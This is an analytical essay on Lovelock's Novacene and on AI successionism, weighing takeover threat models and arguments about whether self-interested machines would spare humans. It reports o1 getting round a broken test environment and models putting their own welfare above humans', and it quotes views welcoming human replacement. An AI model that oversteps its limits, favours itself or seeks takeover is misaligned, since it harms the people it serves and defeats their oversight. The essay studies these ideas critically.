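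The right response for the machines is less clear. Machines that feared losing their cooling system in a disaster would not want to rely on plants and plankton alone, because the same disaster could kill those organisms. They would want a backup that does not depend on living things, and they might sensibly keep both. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* describes much the same combination, in which cyborgs preserve organic life and probably also cool the planet by other means. The machines' need for resilience therefore gives the biosphere some protection, but it protects humans only if they help run or repair the system.

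Machines might also fail to coordinate, a problem Lovelock did not discuss. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat grows in proportion to the scale and speed of computation. Each machine would get the full benefit of its own extra computing, but all of them would share the heat. Humans are in the same position with carbon dioxide, and knowing that they need a mild climate has not stopped them from emitting it. Very intelligent machines might be better at reaching agreements, but a common interest in a cool planet does not guarantee that they would reach one.

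### Caution and low cost

The best self-interested reason to leave the biosphere alone is that it is easier to destroy than to rebuild. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, argues that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and so would do well to keep its options open. Preserving the biosphere would take resources, but perhaps fewer than destroying it and later restoring it.

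As with insurance, keeping the biosphere is worthwhile if its upkeep takes less than the resources needed to rebuild it multiplied by the chance of needing it. If rebuilding took 1,000 times the resources of a century's upkeep, a 1 in 500 chance of needing the biosphere within that century would be reason enough to keep it. Machines could not remove the uncertainty just by thinking fast, because that would not make forests and oceans respond any faster.

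This is a better argument than Lovelock's, because it works even if organic life is not necessary. But it gives less reason to keep humans. The biosphere ran without them for billions of years, so a cautious machine would have little reason to fear that the cooling would fail if they were gone. The machines would also become less cautious as they learned more. *Message to Any Future AI* collects further arguments meant to persuade even a "paperclip maximizer", an AI devoted to a single pointless goal, that preserving humans is in its own interest. Such arguments would be unnecessary if self-interest led machines to keep humans as directly as Lovelock thought.

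An AI would also give up very little by leaving humans alone. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Yudkowsky answers that the small size of the sacrifice doesn't give an AI a reason to make it. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, which he could easily afford to give a stranger but won't unless he wants to.

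Greenblatt accepts this. He thinks an AI with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them. But because keeping them alive would take so few resources, a very slight motive may be enough, and he puts the chance that an AI would have one at about 85 per cent. After allowing for the ways this could fail, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die and the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. They are useful mainly for showing that survival would depend on the AI having a little concern for humans, or making a deal with someone else who does, and not on humans being useful to the climate.

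He makes an exception for impatient AIs, to which even a month's delay might matter a great deal. At Lovelock's ratio, a month would feel like more than 800 years.

### Lovelock's forecasts and the machines of 2026

Lovelock's 2019 forecasts about AI's abilities have been fairly accurate. He expected machines to teach themselves, as AlphaZero had. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, gives the similar example of AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about go to surpassing every human player in three days. Today's leading models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them by trial and error on hard problems, which is closer to what Lovelock had in mind and now produces abilities far beyond board games.

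Lovelock also expected machines to design their successors. His evidence for this, the processor in a mobile phone, was weak, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still decide which models to train and release.

Of Lovelock's predictions, machine autonomy is the furthest from being realised. AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they run in data centres that people build, power and repair. No current system is close to being as self-sufficient as his cyborgs.

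Current AI systems also gain nothing from a cool climate, so their behaviour cannot test the Gaia premise. It can only help show whether greater intelligence leads to restraint.

One incident from 2024 suggests that self-interest need not lead machines to keep humans. OpenAI was testing whether its o1 model could break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the target computer from starting. As Yudkowsky recounts from OpenAI's report, o1 scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It tried to repair the target, then started a new copy with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that training on harder problems produces more tenacious systems. The incident is good evidence of persistence, but it shows little about how a model treats people, since no person was in o1's way.

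A finding closer to Lovelock's scenario came in September 2026, when Nautilus reported that simulated pain can make some AI models override their instructions and put their own welfare ahead of humans'. Lovelock relied on self-interest to protect people, but here something like self-interest worked against them. The effect appeared in some models under artificial conditions, so it does not show how machines with real needs would behave. But it is a reason not to assume that a machine with its own interests will be considerate.

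### Self-interest or training

Lovelock wrote that cyborgs would be eager to keep humans as collaborators out of self-interest, "not because of our imposed rules". AI developers train their models to be helpful and honest and to behave considerately towards people, then test whether the training has worked, rather than relying on the models' self-interest.

MIRI thinks current training methods of this kind change an AI's outward behavior without reliably giving it the goals its developers intend. The AI can give the answers they want on an ethics test without sharing their values, and it may stay docile only as long as that is convenient.

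The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reproduces an exchange in which he points out to Soares that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, though evolution was not directed at making humans kind. AI systems learn by imitating humans, in a setting where kindness to humans is rewarded, so he sees no reason to expect a million times less kindness from them. Soares replies that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, and that most would not turn out well for humans. For example, an AI that granted everyone's wishes might leave only the most careful people alive and well.

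Christiano does find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If they train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability, he expects it to stop being kind.

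## How the book was received and how it compares with other views of AI successors

Most early reviews of *Novacene* were friendly, but few tested its argument. Tim Radford, a science journalist writing in Nature, found it persuasively written but reserved judgement on whether its forecasts would come true. Some of the praise was for Lovelock more than for his thesis. Stephen Cave of the Financial Times calls the book "the collected wisdom of an elder of our tribe", and on the cover of the Penguin Random House paperback, Radford recommends it to anyone who wants "a sense of hyperintelligence in bipedal form", by which he means Lovelock.

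The warmest review, *When Computers Rule the World*, was by Lovelock's friend John Gribbin, a science writer. Gribbin told readers that he had known Lovelock for more than half his life and had written his biography, but said he would have ignored the book if it had been the ramblings of a great mind in decline. He thought Lovelock supported his claims with sound scientific reasoning, and he repeated one of the book's better examples. Airliners carry three autopilot systems in case one fails, but in extreme conditions all three may be unable to cope. They then hand control to pilots who have learned to rely on them, and several fatal crashes have followed. The example supports Lovelock's view that machines will outperform people at difficult tasks. Gribbin did not discuss whether such machines would have any use for people.

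Steven Poole of The Guardian enjoyed the book. The Week Bookshop's *Novacene by James Lovelock* quotes his praise for its "beautiful clarity" and for its contrast with the guilt and self-loathing he found in much environmentalism. But he saw reasonable cause for alarm about an AI takeover, and he called Lovelock's attack on logical reasoning "ropey". A reviewer in Resurgence, an environmental magazine, observed that Lovelock expected AI to be the next step in evolution, not a disaster or a liberation. Roger Lewis gave the book two stars out of five in The Daily Telegraph, which headlined his review "rambling optimism".

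### Lovelock's way of thinking

According to The Week Bookshop, Martha Gill of The Times saw reason to take the book seriously despite its strangeness, because Lovelock had a habit of producing "mad ideas" that proved right. His Gaia hypothesis seemed absurd in the 1970s and now underlies much of climate science.

Appleyard makes a similar defence. He borrows the phrase "mosaic thinking" from the philosopher John Gray, who used it at Lovelock's hundredth birthday party to describe how a pattern of ideas would surface in Lovelock's mind and show him the way forward. Appleyard admits that he wondered whether Lovelock was deranged, first when they met in 1988 and again when he read the draft of *Novacene*, but he came round both times. Lovelock once told him that every idea takes at least 40 years to be accepted.

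Lovelock's record is a good reason to read him carefully, but weak evidence for this forecast. The Gaia hypothesis won support because he and others found mechanisms and measurements to back it. His record on electronic life is short, and he had already changed his mind about whether heat would suit such life.

Lovelock defended his theory by arguing that step-by-step logic cannot explain systems that regulate themselves. Meehan Crist, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found this circular, because Lovelock was telling critics that they cannot understand the theory since nobody can. The Daisyworld model supports her criticism, because it regulates itself, yet one can explain step by step, with a handful of equations, why its temperature settles where it does.

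### Crist on facts and politics

Crist wrote the most searching of the newspaper and magazine reviews. She objected to the lack of citations because Lovelock was sometimes careless with facts. Her example, taken from George Monbiot's review of *A Rough Ride to the Future*, is his claim that a ban on the insecticide DDT caused a massive rise in malaria deaths after Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring* in 1962. In fact, American companies could still make DDT for export, and malaria rose in many countries because mosquitoes became resistant, as Carson had predicted. The mistake is odd because Lovelock's own detector almost certainly supplied evidence for Carson's book.

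Crist also objected to Lovelock's reliance on Moore's law. Lovelock said Moore had been proved right, although growth in the number of transistors on a chip was already showing signs of slowing. Crist was right about the slowdown, but Lovelock's mistake did little to weaken his forecast. AI has kept improving quickly because developers use far more chips and have found better ways to train it.

Crist's main objection is political. Lovelock rejected the idea that the Anthropocene is a crime against nature and called it a product of evolution. Crist thought this made the damage seem inevitable and left no room for justice, because it left out the suffering that a small part of humanity has inflicted on everyone else. "You can ignore politics and power because, hey, it's nature," she wrote.

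She goes slightly too far when she says that Lovelock never considered whether people might cut emissions in time to save civilisation. She herself mentions that he called the reluctance to use nuclear power "auto-genocide", an accusation that makes sense only if people could choose otherwise. But she is right that he neglected politics, and he also neglects it in his account of AI. If cyborgs are simply the next stage of evolution, there is little reason to ask who is building them or who will benefit.

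Lovelock insisted to Appleyard that "this isn't a takeover of the world; it's an evolution," and added that when mammals appeared, the things that already existed went on existing. Many of them did, but evolution also produced humans, who have driven hundreds of other species to extinction. An evolutionary change can therefore still be dangerous for those already here.

Crist ends with a more charitable reading, in which *Novacene* is the work of a man who believes humanity is doomed and wants his life to have meant something. She therefore sees the book as a rejection of nihilism. Lovelock ends his account of the Anthropocene with a "shout of joy" at how much people have learned. Her reading explains how he could be so cheerful about being replaced, but it gives other people no reason to expect the machines to treat them well.

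### A purpose for the universe

Lovelock's cheerfulness also rested on his belief that information is the fundamental property of the cosmos, and that the bit, a single 1 or 0, is the particle from which everything is formed. He thought humans were the first beings through which the universe came to know itself. Cyborgs would continue that process, and intelligent life might finally turn the whole cosmos into information.

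The theologian Marius Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, uses the term "midwife proposal" for the idea that humans' role is to bring a greater intelligence into the world. He finds this idea in Lovelock and in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would merge with machines around 2045. Lovelock expected people to fade away instead. Dorobantu considers the proposal scientifically dubious, theologically problematic and morally dangerous.

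He starts with the physics. Matter can become energy, but information describes the world at a different level, so talk of turning matter into information is probably a category error.

Dorobantu next points out that we see no other civilisations. If the universe tends to produce intelligent life, it should have produced many civilisations in 13.8 billion years, and some should by now be visibly spreading. Lovelock and Kurzweil both replied that humans are the first, which Dorobantu thinks extremely unlikely in such a universe. A more promising explanation is that intelligent life is incredibly improbable, but then a single case cannot show what the universe tends to do. Lovelock was especially vulnerable to this objection because he described human existence in *Novacene* as "a freakish one-off", which would make it poor evidence of a cosmic purpose.

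The moral objection is that a supreme cosmic goal can make people disposable. If the spread of intelligence matters most, a human life may count only for what it adds to that goal, and anyone who resists is doing wrong. Dorobantu accepts that neither Lovelock nor Kurzweil intended this. He also points out that machines could outthink people without experiencing anything, in which case the universe would not have woken up in any sense worth celebrating. This is his best argument because it relies on Lovelock's own values. Lovelock wanted understanding to survive and assumed that cyborgs would have it.

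Dorobantu offers a Christian alternative. Theologians such as Pierre Teilhard de Chardin also thought that the universe becomes conscious in human beings, but for them the purpose is a relationship with God. People are already capable of that relationship, so no further evolutionary step is needed. Readers who do not believe in God will not be persuaded, but they can still ask, as Dorobantu does, what purpose a universe full of intelligence would serve.

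These objections apply to Lovelock's reasons for welcoming the machines, which he needed because he expected machines eventually to replace organic life. They do not affect his argument about temperature, since machines could keep forests for cooling even if the universe had no purpose.

Other scholars have focused on how to classify *Novacene*. Roman Krzanowski (2021), in a review essay on Lovelock's "vision of posthumanism", treats the book as a development of *A Rough Ride to the Future* and describes cyborgs that will rule the Earth. This description is closer to Lovelock's long-term forecast than the partnership his publisher advertised.

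Sagan (2023), in *Gaia Is a Tough Bitch*, criticises Lovelock's late work and argues that the philosopher Bruno Latour's praise for him obscures a more compelling theory of the Earth. The title quotes Margulis, whose version of Gaia differed from Lovelock's. Lovelock drew heavily on cybernetics, which treats a houseplant and a thermostat alike as control systems. Someone who sees the planet this way can say that Gaia would survive if machines replaced the plants. Margulis's version, in which living systems continually produce themselves, makes that replacement harder to justify.

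### A name for an age

The word "Novacene" has since had some use in debates about what to call the present. In *The new Geological Age that never was*, the physicist Orfeu Bertolami (2026) discusses it alongside the Anthropocene, which the International Union of Geological Sciences declined to recognise as a formal epoch in March 2024. The rejected proposal would have dated the Anthropocene from the years after the Second World War, with mud from a Canadian lake as its marker. Lovelock's Novacene follows this unrecognised epoch, which he dates from 1712, more than two centuries earlier than the proposal did.

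Bertolami suggests "Transientocene" instead, because technology now changes too quickly for any one layer of rock to represent the age. This problem would be worse for the Novacene, which Lovelock told Appleyard might last only about a century.

Lovelock relied on the machines' self-interest rather than on human rules. Bertolami writes that Lovelock was moderately optimistic about the Novacene provided that suitable regulation is in place, but the call for regulation is Bertolami's own. He wants governments to tax the replacement of workers by AI-driven machines and to cap the energy those machines use. Lovelock came closest to calling for limits on autonomous weapons, which The Economist reports he considered as foolish as they are deadly.

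### Other believers in AI succession

Successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, predates *Novacene*. It goes back at least to Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who published *Mind Children* in 1988. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, says succession is inevitable and people should not resist it, though the machines may "displace us from existence".

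Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his symposium in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that human extinction would be acceptable because the human spirit would live on in AI, which learns from human writing.

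The table compares these views with two from outside the movement, one held by Yudkowsky and Soares and the other by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who described his hopes for AI in a 2024 essay.

| | Will machines succeed us? | Would that be good? | Why would humans be safe meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock | Yes | Yes | The machines need organic life to keep the Earth cool |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | People can build tame machines to protect them for a while |
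| Sutton | Yes | Yes | He offers no guarantee |
| Faggella | Yes, eventually | Only if the successor is worthy | He offers no guarantee |
| Amodei | Not in the future he hopes for | He does not argue for it | They will be safe only if people manage the risks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, if anyone builds superintelligence | No | They would not be safe |

Lovelock shares a good deal with the successionists. Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the arrival of designed beings is one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. This sequence resembles Lovelock's three uses of sunlight, but on a larger scale. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, speaks of faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. Faggella compares humanity to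 a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asks whether AI might carry it further. Lovelock similarly hoped that understanding would spread outwards from the Earth.

Faggella is more careful in one respect than Lovelock, who set no test that cyborgs had to pass. Faggella treats consciousness as part of what makes a successor worth having, which at least recognises Dorobantu's worry about machines that feel nothing.

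Lovelock's distinctive contribution is his answer to the last question in the table. Moravec also imagined a comfortable retirement for humanity, but in his 1999 book *Robot* he thought people would have to arrange it by building superintelligent machines tame enough to look after them. Lovelock thought no arrangement would be necessary, so he promised more than the other successionists did to the people who will live through the change. But if the machines turn out not to need people, his position offers less protection than Moravec's, because he made no other provision for humanity.

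Lovelock is also hard to place among people who look forward to the end of human rule. Adam Kirsch's essay *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End* traces that attitude to two apparently opposite groups: environmentalists disgusted by what humans have done to the planet, and technology enthusiasts who want to move beyond human nature. Lovelock shared the environmentalists' concern for the planet but little of their disgust. Like the technology enthusiasts, he welcomed the machines, but he had no interest in upgrading human beings.

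### The humanist objection

The simplest objection to successionism is that it judges humanity from a point of view nobody has. The Vox reporter argues that things are valuable only to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. If so, Lovelock's claim that cyborgs are better equipped to understand the cosmos does not settle whether people should make way for them, because people have a preference about that and the cosmos does not.

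Successionists reply that this is prejudice in favour of one's own species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Faggella told his audience that it would be a mistake to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes". Successionists also point out that humans will change over a million years whatever happens. Vox's reporter accepts this and thinks humanists need a better account of which changes to embrace, because people have been altering themselves at least since farming reshaped their jaws.

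Successionists can fairly call it prejudice to say that only humans can matter, but that doesn't show that machines should replace humans. A parent can believe that other people's children matter as much as their own without agreeing that those children should take their own children's place. Similarly, someone could give full moral weight to conscious machines and still refuse to hand over the Earth. Most people have also never agreed to be replaced, and a small group of engineers has no right to decide that for them.

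Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, says in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that Page and Sutton are "playing dice with humanity's future". He would make it a crime to try to build AI that could overpower people and has self-interest by design. Lovelock's cyborgs fit that description, and Lovelock relied on their self-interest to keep people safe.

In a Commonweal discussion of Kirsch's book on the subject, Meilaender, Haught and colleagues consider whether Christianity, humanism or democracy has the resources to resist such ideas. Democracy has the most obvious practical means, since governments can regulate the companies that build AI.

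### Safety by human choice

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* takes its title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which computers watch over people and animals in a "cybernetic meadow". Lovelock quotes the same poem in *Novacene*. In his version, the machines watch over living things because the machines need them.

Amodei expects powerful AI to bring enormous benefits, including 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. But he sees no strong reason to think AI will naturally favour democracy and peace, so he says people will have to work for both. He also doubts that fast thinking is enough to transform the world quickly, because experiments take time and cells grow at their own pace. Lovelock paid much less attention to such limits.

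Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in a hopeful account of it. Still, people can check parts of his approach as they go. Developers can test a model before releasing it and hold it back if it behaves badly, whereas nobody could confirm Lovelock's guarantee until machines were already in charge of the planet. But Amodei's approach depends on companies and governments acting responsibly while they compete with one another. Lovelock had little confidence that people could do that, and his thesis had the attraction of not requiring it.
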